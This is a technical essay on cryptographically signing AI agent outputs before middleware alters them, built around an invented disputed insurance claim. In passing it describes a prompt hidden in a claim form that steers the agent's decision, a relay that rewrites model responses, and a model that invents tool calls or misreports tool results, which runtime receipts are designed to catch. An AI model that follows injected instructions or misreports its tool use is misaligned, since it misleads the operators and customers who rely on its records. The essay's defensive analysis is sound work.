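# Signing an AI agent's output before middleware changes it, and what the signature proves

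## The problem of the altered output, and the tools used against it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps, calls tools such as databases or payment systems, and produces outputs that people or other programs act on. Usually one organisation, the operator, runs the agent for its own purposes, as a bank or an insurer might, and another, the provider, runs the language model, which the agent calls over an interface. The agent's output usually passes through other software, called middleware, before it reaches the recipient. Middleware may log the output, filter it, strip out personal data, change its format or hold it until a person has looked at it, so the recipient may receive something different from what the agent produced.

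Usually nobody minds that middleware has altered an agent's output, but it matters when someone asks weeks later what the agent originally produced and only an altered copy survives. One remedy is to sign the output before middleware can change it. A component called the recorder takes the output at the agent boundary, the point where it has left the agent but has not yet reached any middleware. The output at this point is called the raw output. The recorder computes a short fingerprint of the raw output and signs that fingerprint. The cryptography is old and standard, but it is harder to work out what one can conclude from a valid signature.

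### A disputed claim

The following case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. An insurer's AI agent reads a customer's claim and outputs "approve, 4800.00". A formatter rewrites the number as 4800, and a rule then caps it at 2500. A human reviewer releases the result, and the insurer pays 2500. The customer disputes the amount because she believes the system approved her claim in full and somebody cut it afterwards.

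The insurer will check its logs, which will contain the 4800 figure if the logging component sits before the cap, and only 2500 if it sits after. In either case, the insurer controls the logs and could have edited them, so the customer has no particular reason to believe them.

### What middleware does to an output

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, includes ready-made tools for many of these alterations. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes a component that searches text for personal data and either replaces each item with a label, masks it (leaving, say, the last four digits of a card number), replaces it with a hash, or stops with an error. The guide also has sample code for a filter that sends the agent's finished answer to a second language model and replaces the whole answer with a stock refusal if that model judges it unsafe. Operators can stack such components so that each one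 works on the previous one's output.

People can also change an agent's output. LangChain's *human in the loop* guide explains how to put a reviewer between an agent and its tools. The reviewer can approve a proposed action, reject it, answer in the tool's place, or edit the action before it runs. These edits are a normal part of the system, so the action that runs may differ from the one the model proposed.

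Some providers filter a model's output before the operator's agent receives it. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes the filters for personally identifiable information (PII) that Amazon's cloud service applies to the models it serves. They can replace a response with a preset message or mask single items with tags such as {NAME}. The filters process only text, so if the model writes a customer's email address into the arguments of a tool call, the address goes through unmasked, even if the filters mask PII elsewhere in the same output. Operators can also set a filter to report what it detects without changing the content, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so the presence of a filter is not evidence that the text changed.

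Logging software also alters output. ArkForge's *Agent Output Mutation* (2026) lists truncation of long strings, added timestamps, and re-serialisation, in which a program reads a structured data object and writes it out again with the same content but perhaps different spacing or field order. ArkForge sells a recording service and the post is sales material, but logging systems commonly make these changes. ArkForge proposes capturing the proof before any middleware runs.

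Most of these changes are legitimate, and some are legal duties. In *AEX*, a proposal for signing what language-model interfaces return, Guan (2026) argues that a scheme that treated every rewrite as tampering would be unusable in many real deployments, while one that accepted every rewrite would erase the history of the output. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) addresses a hostile case, in which a relay between agent and model silently alters the model's responses. Its defence is to have a gateway on the model's side sign the responses, so that a check on the agent's side detects the change.

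The insurer's cap could be either kind. It may enforce a limit of 2500 in the customer's policy for this sort of damage, or a manager may have added it last month to save money. The payment system receives the same text in both cases, so comparing texts can't show which kind it is.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and timestamps

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always produces the same hash, but even a small change to the input produces one with no visible resemblance to the first. Changing "approve, 4800.00" to "approve, 4800" alters the hash as thoroughly as cutting the payment to 2500 would, even though the amount stays the same.

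NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, requires a hash function to make it computationally infeasible to find an input that yields a given hash, or to find two different inputs that yield the same hash. Without the second requirement, the insurer could prepare one output for 4800 and another for 2500 with the same hash, and later produce whichever suited it.

A hash also hides the text behind it, but only if the text is hard to guess. Guan warns that an observer can try likely candidates until one matches. For example, an ordinary computer can hash "approve" with each of the million amounts from 0.00 to 9999.99 in seconds.

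Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who made it. An insurer could replace the hash of "approve, 4800.00" in its own files with the hash of "approve, 2500". A digital signature addresses this with a pair of matching keys. The recorder keeps the private key secret, and the public key can go to anyone. The signing algorithm takes the private key and some data and returns a short value, the signature. The checking algorithm takes the public key, the data and the signature, and returns yes or no. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital one depends on the data, so a signature copied onto a record with different data would fail the check.

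All of this depends on keeping the private key secret, as NIST stresses. Someone who steals the recorder's key can sign anything in its name. NIST also does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for any insurer that must keep records for decades.

A timestamp is a statement that certain data existed at a certain time. In the simplest form, the recorder writes the time from its own clock into the record. In a stronger form, the recorder sends a hash of the data to a separate timestamp authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the hash and time together.

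### How a record comes about, and how someone checks it

Applied to the claim, these tools work in five steps.

1. The agent outputs "approve, 4800.00". The recorder takes these sixteen characters at the agent boundary, before the formatter runs.
2. The recorder computes their hash.
3. It writes the hash into an output record, together with such things as its own name, the time and a random number that it uses only once, and signs the whole record with its private key.
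4. The output travels on through the formatter, the cap and the review. The record goes into storage. Somebody should store the original text too, because the hash will not give it back.
5. After the complaint, a verifier (the customer's lawyer, an auditor, a court's expert) obtains the record, the recorder's public key and the text that the insurer presents as the original. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the text and compares the result with the hash in the record.

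The hashes match if the insurer presents "approve, 4800.00", but not if it presents "approve, 2500". A mismatch shows the verifier that this is not the text the recorder signed, but not who changed it or whether they were allowed to.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a working prototype of the last step. The operator's own runtime (the software in which the agent executes) hashes and signs each output, and the agent never holds the key. The verifier looks up the signer in a list of public keys it already trusts and confirms that the key in the record matches the listed one and has not been revoked. It then checks the signature and the validity dates, and recomputes the hash over the exact bytes it received. It also rejects any record whose random number it has seen before, so that nobody can pass off an old record as a new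 one. Signing added little delay, averaging 0.171 milliseconds per step of a small test workflow on a laptop.

### Five questions inside "is it authentic?"

Suppose the record passes verification and the customer's lawyer asks whether it is authentic. That question combines at least five others: whether the bytes are the same, who signed them, when they were signed, whether the agent produced them, and whether they are correct. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances that a signature provides, that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The lawyer probably also wants to know when the record was signed, whether the agent produced it, and whether it is correct.

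A signature is best suited to checking whether the bytes are the same as those the recorder signed. Given the right public key, a valid signature and a matching hash establish that the text being examined is identical to the signed text. If the formatter had already run before signing, the signature would be just as valid for the formatter's output, "approve, 4800".

A signature shows that somebody with the private key made it. To identify that person, the verifier needs a certificate, in which a trusted third party ties the public key to its owner, or an equivalent such as Liu and Yu's list. NIST observes that without that tie, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The customer's lawyer should therefore ask where the public key came from. A recent email from the insurer would be poor evidence of who owns it.

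A signature alone is almost no evidence of when a record was signed. If the record is dated 3 March, the signature shows only that the signer wrote that date in it. NIST (2009) recommended that a signing time inside a signed message be given no weight unless the verifier can trust its accuracy. A timestamp authority can supply some of that trust. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn the recommendation, for reasons unrelated to this point. The withdrawal proposal (NIST, 2025) cited fuller and more relevant guidance on timestamps from outside standards bodies.

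The signature does not mathematically prove that the agent produced the signed bytes, because the recorder signs whatever arrives at its input. If the insurer's software had sent it "approve, 2500" and discarded the agent's real output, the resulting record would pass every check. Liu and Yu assume that the runtime faithfully signs the bytes it releases, and they acknowledge that if it does not, the evidence no longer reflects the runtime's output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, describes a similar limit for records in which each participant signs for its own agents' actions. Such a record proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. Whether a signed record is good evidence of what the agent produced therefore depends on where the recorder sits and who controls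 it, and in the claims case the insurer may well control everything.

A signature cannot show whether 4800.00 was the right amount. A customer could hide a sentence in the claim form that instructs the agent to approve the full sum. The agent might obey, and the recorder would sign the result like any other. Liu and Yu acknowledge that their record would faithfully attest to an output that an attacker directed, and that preventing such an output takes a separate control. Guan likewise disclaims any proof that an output is true or that no hidden prompt shaped it.

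### Two meanings of "attestation"

Both of these papers use the term "attestation" for their signed statements, as do many products. In this broad sense, an attestation is any signed statement, and it is as trustworthy as its signer. The insurer's output record is an attestation in this sense, and making one requires no special hardware.

Hardware engineers use the word "attestation" more narrowly. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor can measure the code loaded there, in effect by hashing it, and sign the measurement with a key that belongs to the hardware. A remote party can then check which program is running in the TEE. Guan distinguishes hardware attestation, which concerns what code is running and in what environment, from a signed output statement, which concerns which output an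 issuer vouched for. The issuer may use a TEE to sign the statement but does not need one.

Software signatures and hardware attestations are easy to confuse in a sales conversation. If the insurer is told that its claims agent's outputs are "attested", it may think a chip attests to the model, when it has only bought a program on a rented server that signs whatever it receives. It could also make the reverse mistake of treating a hardware attestation as proof of an output. An attestation that the approved recorder software was running is not evidence about "approve, 4800.00" unless something also ties that output to that run.

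## Where the recorder stands and what it can see

A recorder signs whatever reaches its input, so its position in the system determines what its records are about. Real outputs take several forms between the language model and the payment system, though the insurer's case showed only one, "approve, 4800.00", passing from the agent to the middleware. "Sign the raw output" could refer to any of these forms, and signing any one of them leaves something out of the record.

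### Four candidates for "raw output"

The earliest candidate is the model's tokens, the word fragments it generates. They exist only on the provider's machines, and the insurer never receives all of them. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives callers at most a summary of it. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the billed output token count will not match the count in the response. A hash of the tokens would cover everything the model generated, but only the provider could compute it, and the insurer would not have the full text to check it against.

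At the next point, the recorder captures the response as it leaves the provider, which may already have filtered it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four large providers and found output filters at all of them. Amazon's customers configure their own filters. Google lets customers set thresholds for some kinds of content and runs other filters that they cannot adjust. Anthropic filters on its own servers and flags a refusal in a field of the response. OpenAI offers a separate moderation service, which the caller can use before or after requesting an answer. If a provider's filter has replaced the customer's name with {NAME}, a record made from the response covers {NAME}, and the insurer can't recover the name from it.

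The response reaches the insurer as JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. A software library parses it into an object in the computer's memory, possibly losing some of the data, and the agent's code then works with that object. A developer using Google's agent toolkit reported in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a forum post, that the toolkit appeared to strip one field from the model's responses before saving them, and that Google's service then rejected the next request. A recorder that hashed the saved objects would have signed responses that were already missing that field. It would also have to convert each object back to text before hashing it, which can change the bytes.

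The last candidate is the agent's final text alone, "approve, 4800.00". A lawyer can read it, but it leaves out the steps that produced it, which may include a dozen model calls and the use of several tools. If the agent pays claims by calling a payment tool, the arguments of that call are the output that moves the money, and a closing message such as "I have approved the claim" is only the agent's account of what it did.

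The right form depends on the dispute the insurer expects. The customer's complaint is about what the agent decided, so the final text or the payment call would be enough. If the insurer wanted to blame the provider for a faulty model, it would need the provider's response. A hash alone doesn't show which of the four forms it covers, so the record has to name the form.

### Observing an output and signing a submission

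Whichever form the insurer chooses, the output can reach the recorder in two ways. The recorder can sit in the data path, where it observes the output, hashes it and forwards the same bytes. Or another program can hold the output and submit a copy, which the recorder signs without having observed the original.

The difference matters when the calling program is faulty or dishonest. If a working recorder in the data path signed "approve, 2500", then the formatter received "approve, 2500". A submission doesn't guarantee this, because the insurer's code could give one text to the recorder and another to the formatter.

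Even a recorder in the data path gives no evidence about what happened before the output reached it. Moving the recorder closer to the model leaves fewer programs in between, but usually makes it harder to install.

### Inside the agent, and in the runtime around it

The easiest recorder to add is a few lines in the agent's own code. It signs what the agent submits, which can be anything that code holds, including parsed responses, tool calls and the final text. Its key sits in the same process as the agent, so a bug or a hidden instruction that takes over the agent's code may also reach the key or skip the signing step. In *Notarized Agents*, a survey of such schemes that also proposes one, Figuera (2026) objects that the code that misbehaves also writes the record.

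An operator can move the recorder and its key out of the agent and into the runtime, as Liu and Yu did in their prototype. Basu (2026) develops this design for tool calls in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The aim is to catch a language model that misreports what its tools returned or claims to have used a tool it never called.

Suppose a user asks an agent how many emails Alice has sent. The model requests a search, and the runtime runs it and gets three emails. The runtime writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the search terms, a hash of the raw result, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as the sender's name, and the time. It adds a code computed with a secret key and stores the receipt. Then it passes the search result and the receipt's identifier to the model. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt that supports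 it. If the answer mentions five emails or cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the checking software flags the claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial cases in four languages, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean cases and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common in the test, and their detection rates average about 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% for the best rival method in the comparison. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

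For tool calls, the recorder is in the data path. The runtime executes the call itself, so the model cannot use the tool without leaving a receipt. The design does not sign the agent's final answer, however, and it produces no receipts when agents browse the web through their own tools, which the runtime does not control. For those agents, Basu falls back on other checks, such as fetching each cited page again. Installing the recorder also takes more work than adding a library, because the operator needs an adapter for every tool to define which facts the receipt should hold.

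The published formula also leaves the number of results and the extracted facts out of the secret code, which covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Basu writes that a change to the number of results would invalidate the code, but someone with access to the stored receipts could change three emails to five and the code would still match. To catch this, a verifier would need the raw result to check its hash and count the emails again. The language model has no access to the stored receipts, so the omission does not undermine the experiment, but it would matter in a dispute with an operator that does have access.

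Figuera makes the broader criticism that the receipts offer no defence against a compromised operator, because the runtime belongs to the operator's side. Basu's threat model does not cover that case. The insurer could use such receipts to catch its agent inventing a damage report, but a customer who suspects the insurer could not rely on them.

### Why a shared-key code convinces only those who hold the key

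The secret code on Basu's receipts is an HMAC, a short value computed from some data and a secret key. Checking it means recomputing the value with the same key and comparing the two, so anyone who can check the code can also make one. A digital signature avoids this because its public key can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

Suppose the insurer shows the customer's lawyer a receipt for "approve, 2500". The lawyer can't check it without the key. If the insurer hands over the key, the lawyer can confirm that the code matches, but the insurer could have computed that code the same morning. The lawyer could also use the key to make receipts, so if the lawyer later produced one for "approve, 4800.00", the court would have no reason to believe that one either.

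An HMAC is convincing only to someone who holds the key, trusts everyone else who holds it, and knows that they did not make the code themselves. Basu's runtime both makes and checks the codes, so an HMAC suits its purpose. A signature is better for evidence that outsiders must check, and speed is no reason to avoid it, since signing took Liu and Yu's prototype a fraction of a millisecond. The insurer would still hold the private key and could sign a false record. But the lawyer could check the record without being able to forge one, so the insurer could not claim that the lawyer had made it.

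### A proxy beside the agent

A proxy is a separate program that takes the agent's messages and passes them on. Several products put one between an agent and its tools. Figuera describes Pipelock, which signs from a separate process next to the agent's runtime, and Attested Intelligence, whose proxy signs a receipt for every tool call. Such a recorder is in the data path, so it receives both the request with its arguments and the reply. The signing key is held outside the agent's process, so even a complete takeover of that process need not expose it.

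The key still belongs to whoever runs the proxy, usually the operator. Pipelock's makers list signing by an independent third party as a future feature, and Figuera reports that they have not yet released it. Figuera proposes giving the key to the service that receives the agent's call.

Installing a proxy can be as simple as changing the address to which the agent sends its calls, though the operator then has another service to keep running. Bypassing it is just as simple unless network rules block every other route, and an outsider usually can't inspect those rules. Some actions never reach the proxy. If the agent calculates the customer's deductible with a function in its own process, it sends no message for the proxy to sign. The final answer may also reach the customer by a different route from the tool calls.

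A proxy can itself be middleware, as many operators use one to translate between providers' formats so that the same agent can call different companies' models. A recorder placed after such a proxy signs the translated version. Helix's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes developers running Google's Gemini models through translating proxies. The first tool call worked, but the next request failed because Google's models require the return of an encrypted field from their earlier response, the same field that the forum user's toolkit lost.

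### The provider's edge, and what providers already sign

A recorder at the provider's edge would sign each response just before it left the provider's network. *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes this arrangement as a defense against hostile relays. The provider would hold the key, and none of the insurer's software would have touched the text before it was signed. The insurer would have little to build, but it would have to store the exact response along with the signature. It could still hide an awkward answer by withholding both. The record would also end at the response, so if the agent combined six responses into one decision, the provider's signatures would not cover that decision.

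Only the provider can install such a recorder. Using documentation saved in May 2026, Ansari found that none of the four providers issues a certificate tying a finished output to its input and the model that produced it. Anthropic and Google do attach something they call a signature. OpenAI checks that a tool call has the right structure but does not sign it, and AWS keeps audit logs but does not sign individual calls.

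A Claude response can contain a thinking block, which holds a summary of the model's reasoning and a field named "signature". Anthropic describes this field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the caller sends back unchanged in later requests when a conversation continues or uses tools. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the API then uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field, an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning that preserves context between steps. Google's newer models return an error if a required signature is missing.

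These fields let a provider recognise its own model's reasoning, but they are of little use to a customer's lawyer because the check runs inside the provider's service. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports searching session logs for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Anthropic holds the key, as McCanna notes, and the user's machine never receives it. Ansari likewise says that the signatures give the provider continuity and integrity but do not give third parties provenance they can verify.

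The fields also cover the model's reasoning, while this dispute is about its answer. In Anthropic's example, the thinking block has a signature and the block with the answer has none. So even with the key, the lawyer could not use the field to show that Claude wrote "approve, 4800.00". The signature does not cover the readable reasoning either. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the visible text is always a summary and never Claude's raw reasoning, although Ansari lists a setting that returns it. Google can attach its field to a text or a tool call, but the field still holds reasoning. When a Gemini model makes several tool calls at once, Google attaches the field only to the first.

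If the lawyer sent a Claude thinking block back to Anthropic's interface, acceptance or rejection would be only weak evidence of whether the block was genuine. The interface can strip out thinking blocks from earlier turns, so a successful request does not show that anything checked the block. A rejection does not prove forgery either. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident in January in which requests failed with "invalid signature" errors, and the company advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms that serve Claude.

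### An outside service: the case of ArkForge

An operator can also hire another company to run the recorder and hold the key, so the operator can't sign records by itself. How much this helps depends on whether that company observes the output or receives a submission, and ArkForge's service can do either.

ArkForge's March 2026 post on altered outputs includes a short code sample. The operator's code runs the agent and stores the result in a variable called "response". It then calls ArkForge's "prove" function with the address of an approvals system as the target, "response" as the payload, and labels for the agent and the task. After that, "response" goes to the middleware. ArkForge claims this proves the original output at the moment the agent generated it.

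The sample code doesn't support that claim. ArkForge's service has no contact with the agent. Between the first step and the second, the operator's code holds the output, and one added line could change 4800.00 to 2500. ArkForge would then sign "approve, 2500" without detecting the change. The same code supplies the agent's name in the record. Glama's *certify call*, a directory entry for ArkForge's tool, lists the agent's identity as an optional argument that the caller fills in. The record shows that someone with access to the operator's account submitted this text under this label. The text matches the agent's output if the operator's code passed it on unchanged, which is what the customer doubts.

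In its post, ArkForge rejects middleware's own version tracking because middleware controls what it logs and could log only the final version. The code that calls "prove" has the same control over what it submits.

A submission still protects the customer against an insurer that changes its account later, but not against one that submitted a false text from the start. If the insurer submitted "approve, 4800.00" on 3 March, it would need ArkForge's help to replace that record with one showing 2500 after the complaint arrives.

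The current product offers more than the sample code suggests. ArkForge's *Evidence of what your AI agents sent and received* describes a proxy. The agent sends ArkForge a payload and the address of the service to call. ArkForge forwards the payload, receives the service's response, hashes and signs both, and returns the response with the proof. ArkForge therefore observes the response before any of the operator's code can alter it, but it still receives the payload as a submission from the agent.

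How much this helps the customer depends on whether the agent's output is in the payload or the response. If the target is a language model's provider, the response is the model's answer, and ArkForge has a first-hand record of it as it left the provider. If the target is the insurer's approvals system, as in the March example, the agent's output is the payload, and ArkForge has observed only the approvals system's reply. The operator also chooses the target. A response from a server that the insurer runs is no more reliable than the insurer's word, so a verifier should check the target's address before relying on the proof. On its company page, ArkForge claims only that a specific call happened, with a certain payload and response. The proxy design supports that claim much better than the design in the March post does.

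ArkForge acknowledges that its signature relies on its own key. To reduce that reliance, it groups proofs into batches and sends a hash of each batch to an outside timestamp authority and a public log. According to ArkForge's *Full Content Index for LLMs*, a batch closes after 100 proofs or ten minutes, and until then a proof carries only ArkForge's signature. The outside services add evidence of when a record existed, but not of where its text came from, because they receive only the hash.

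To install the service, the operator changes one call in its code. ArkForge says the service typically adds about 200 milliseconds per call, and its paid plans cost 29 euros a month for 5,000 proofs or 149 euros for 50,000. In its March post, ArkForge assigns a team that makes about 300 proofs a day to the cheaper plan, but that is about 9,000 a month, well over the limit. ArkForge promises permanent storage on its company page but one year in its technical summary, and an insurer with long-running claims would want to clear this up before signing a contract. ArkForge also truncates large payloads, which it lists in the March post as a fault of logging software, so the insurer should ask whether the hash covers the whole text or the shortened one. If the insurer routes its claims agent through the proxy, its customers' claims will pass through another company's servers in readable form.

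## Turning an output into a signed record

Once the insurer has chosen which form of the output to capture, the recorder has to write it as bytes, hash the bytes and sign a record of the result. Programmers can do each of these steps in several ways, and two programs that do them differently will disagree about whether a record is genuine. The examples below use an agent that answers in JSON. For the disputed claim, its output is:

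```
{"claim":"C-1042","amount":4800.00}
```

### Building the record

The recorder first selects the data. The agent's object may arrive inside a larger response, next to an identifier and a count of tokens, so the record has to state whether the hash covers the object alone or the whole response. The recorder then writes the selected data as bytes, hashes them, and puts the hash into a second JSON object together with some context. It writes this second object as bytes too, and signs those. A simple record could look like this, with words in place of the real hashes and signature:

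```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "output-record/v1",
    "covers": "final answer, exact bytes, SHA-256",
    "output_hash": "(64 characters)",
    "request_hash": "(64 characters)",
    "nonce": "(random number)",
    "issued_at": "2026-03-03T10:15:30Z",
    "key_id": "claims-recorder-7"
  },
  "signature": "(128 characters)"
}
```

A signature cannot cover itself, so every format needs a rule for separating it from the data it covers. In this layout, the signature covers only the contents of "payload". Other formats keep all the fields at one level, and the verifier deletes the signature field before checking. A program that emptied the field instead of deleting it would check the signature against different bytes and reject a genuine record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a proposed format for recording what AI agents had permission to do,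 forbids emptying the field.

Finally, the recorder returns the record, stores it, or does both. Guan's AEX adds the record to the model's response as one extra field and leaves the rest unchanged, so that existing software keeps working. The recipient gets the record with the output, but middleware that rebuilds the response may drop the field. Storing a second copy protects against loss in transit. If a client marks the record as required, a service that cannot supply one should return an error rather than an unsigned answer.

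### The verifier's checks, in order

Farley and Guan both describe checking procedures, and so does *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), which proposes another format. Together, these procedures give seven steps for checking the insurer's record.

1. Parse the record. Reject it if a required field is missing, has the wrong form or appears twice.
2. Read the type and version. Reject the record if the checking software does not implement the rules for them.
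3. Look up the key identifier in a source outside the record, and confirm that the key belongs to the recorder and was valid on the date in question.
4. Separate the signature, write the remaining data as bytes under the format's rules, and check the signature with that key.
5. Hash the output that the insurer presents, using the method named in the record, and compare the result with the output hash.
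6. Do the same with the request.
7. Compare the nonce and the time with what the verifier expects.

Until step 4 succeeds, the verifier must treat every field in the record as text that anyone could have written. The earlier steps use the type and the key identifier only to find out how to check the signature. If step 4 fails, somebody altered the record or the verifier has the wrong key. If step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails, the record is sound but belongs to a different output.

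Step 7 depends on the purpose of the check. If an agent presents a record as permission to act now, Farley recommends rejecting anything more than 24 hours old by default. An auditor should not apply this limit, because it would reject every record in an audit of last year's claims.

### Exact bytes or a canonical form

Suppose the formatter passes the agent's object on like this:

```
{"amount":4800,"claim":"C-1042"}
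```

Most programs would treat the two texts as equal, because the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning and 4800.00 is the same number as 4800. But the original has 35 bytes and the new text has 32, so their hashes differ.

A canonical form removes such differences before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines the form that AEX and Farley's receipts both use. A program parses the text and writes the object out again with no spaces between elements, the fields sorted by name, and every string and number written as JavaScript would write it. It also sorts the fields of nested objects but keeps lists in their original order.

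In the agent's output, sorting puts "amount" before "claim", and the number rule turns 4800.00 into 4800. The result is identical to the formatter's text, which is already in canonical form, so both objects have the same canonical hash.

| Change to the output | Hash of exact bytes | Hash of canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in another order, or extra spaces | Differs | Same |
| Number 4800.00 becomes 4800 | Differs | Same |
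| String "4800.00" becomes "4800" | Differs | Differs |
| Number 4800 becomes 2500 | Differs | Differs |
| Letter ë becomes the escape code \u00eb | Differs | Same |
| Letter ë becomes a plain e plus a combining mark | Differs | Differs |
| Number 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 | Differs | Same, if the parser rounds |

The last row is dangerous because both of its numbers become 9007199254740992 in double precision, the common format in which JCS assumes programs store numbers. That format holds about 16 significant digits. If these were bank account numbers, somebody could redirect a payment from one account to the other without changing the canonical hash. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to write such numbers as strings, but a program that applies the canonical form after an ordinary parser has run receives the rounded number and cannot detect the rounding.

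They also expect applications to avoid this number format for money, because of rounding. If an insurer follows this advice and writes "amount":"4800.00" as a string, the formatter's "4800" gives a different hash under either method. The insurer's own software can also change strings, because some parsers convert them to native numbers or dates and write them back in a different form. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, "055" comes back as "55" and a time gains three zeros for milliseconds, which would make a genuine record fail verification.

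Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has two ways to write some accented letters. The ë in a customer's name, Zoë, can be one character or an e followed by a combining mark. JCS deliberately keeps whichever form it receives, so if any component between the recorder and the archive converts one form into the other, the hashes no longer match even though the names look identical on screen.

JSON text can also contain the same field twice:

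```
{"claim":"C-1042","amount":2500,"amount":4800}
```

Chueayen points out that parsers disagree about which value counts when an object has duplicate keys. JCS forbids such objects, and Chueayen's verifiers must reject them while reading the text, because many parsers silently keep one value and drop the other. Hashing the exact bytes does not resolve the ambiguity. The hash covers both amounts, so the payment system could read 2500 and the auditor 4800 from a text that matches the record. A careful recorder would flag this output instead of signing it without comment.

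For evidence, hashing the exact bytes is safer as long as somebody keeps them. A canonical form works only if the signer's and the verifier's software apply the rules identically, and Farley warns of attacks that exploit a difference between the bytes one program signed and those another checked. But many databases store JSON in parsed form and return it with different spacing or field order. If the insurer keeps its outputs only in such a database, the original bytes are lost and only a canonical hash can still match. A recorder can also include both hashes. If the byte hash fails and the canonical hash matches, the verifier knows the change was one of those marked "same" in the table.

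The same choice arises for the record, since the signature covers its bytes. Rundgren and colleagues favour a canonical form because the signed object remains ordinary JSON that people can read in a log. The DSSE format avoids canonical forms by carrying the content as base64, which formatting tools don't change. Sigstore's *package dsse*, the documentation for a library from an open-source signing project, describes this layout.

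### What each context field prevents

**Request hash.** The words "approve, 4800.00" would fit any claim. Without a link to the request, the insurer could take a genuine record from another customer's file and present it as the answer to this one. A claim number in the output helps, but the same claim may have gone through the agent twice with different instructions. AEX calculates one hash for the request and one for the output and calls them commitments, because each fixes a value without displaying it:

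```
request_commit = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))
output_commit  = SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ JCS(O))
```

The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. R is the request, N is an optional nonce, and O is the complete response without the AEX field. B specifies which parts of the request the hash covers. A client can bind the entire request, everything except certain top-level fields, or only certain top-level fields. Clients need this choice because gateways often add tracking numbers or routing hints, and these harmless additions would keep a hash of the whole request from matching.

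When a commitment uses a list of included fields, AEX also records which of those fields were absent from the request. Suppose the insurer lists "messages", "model" and "tools", and sends a request without tools. If a gateway then inserts a "tools" field, the commitment no longer matches the request. AEX allows a second commitment for the request that the service executed, for example after filling in default settings. Signed receipts can cover changes that a trusted intermediary made.

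Chueayen requires the hash to cover the request before any redaction, so that someone with the original can reproduce the hash. A match shows that a candidate text produces the hash the issuer signed, but it does not by itself prove that the issuer ever received that text.

The nonce is a single-use random number that prevents replay, the reuse of an old record as a new one. In AEX, the client chooses the nonce and the issuer puts it into the signed record. When the client gets its nonce back, it can tell that the record was signed after the nonce was chosen. If the recorder chooses the nonce instead, the verifier has to keep a list of every nonce it has already accepted to detect a replay.

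The recorded time stops people from presenting an old permission as a current one. Farley's receipts contain no nonce unless the implementer adds one, so a receipt replayed within the recommended 24 hours would pass. The signer also supplies the time, so it cannot reveal that the signer backdated a record.

The **key identifier** lets the verifier look up one key and its validity dates. An organisation may have many keys, some retired and some only for testing. A verifier that tried each key until one worked might accept a signature from a key that the insurer had withdrawn after a theft. Farley puts the identifier both beside the signature, where the signature does not cover it, and in the signed data. The two copies must match.

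**Type label.** *Signing data structures the right way*, a post from the key-management software project FOKS, describes an attack in which a signature on one kind of object is accepted as a signature on another. In its example, a system signs the root of a data tree, and an attacker presents the same bytes as an order to revoke a key. According to FOKS, such attacks have succeeded against Bitcoin, TLS (the protocol that secures websites), AWS and others.

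The insurer would be exposed if it used one key for output records and payment orders and both contained just a claim number and an amount. A signature on the agent's proposal to pay 4800 would then also work as an order to pay it. A label inside the signed bytes prevents this. AEX puts a different label in front of each kind of data, as in the formulas above. DSSE also states the length of the label and of the content. If the insurer signed the agent's output directly under the label "claim-decision", the signed bytes would be:

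```
DSSEv1 14 claim-decision 35 {"claim":"C-1042","amount":4800.00}
```

The two lengths fix where the label ends and the content begins, so nobody can move characters from one to the other.

### A key inside the record does not identify the signer

Chueayen's receipts include the signer's full public key, so anyone can check the signature without looking anything up, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose an employee of the insurer writes a new record with the hash of the 2500 version, generates a new key pair, inserts the new public key and signs. The signature is valid under the key in the record. It shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not who signed it.

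For this reason Chueayen requires verifiers to obtain the issuer's key separately and check that it matches the one in the record. Farley forbids verifiers to rely on an embedded key unless they can confirm it through an outside source, and calls a signature under an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. That claim is right about deliberate deception but goes a little far for accidental damage, since verifiers can detect a damaged log entry even with an embedded key. Farley added the rule about embedded keys only in the second revision of the proposal, after a public test of an earlier version exposed the gap.

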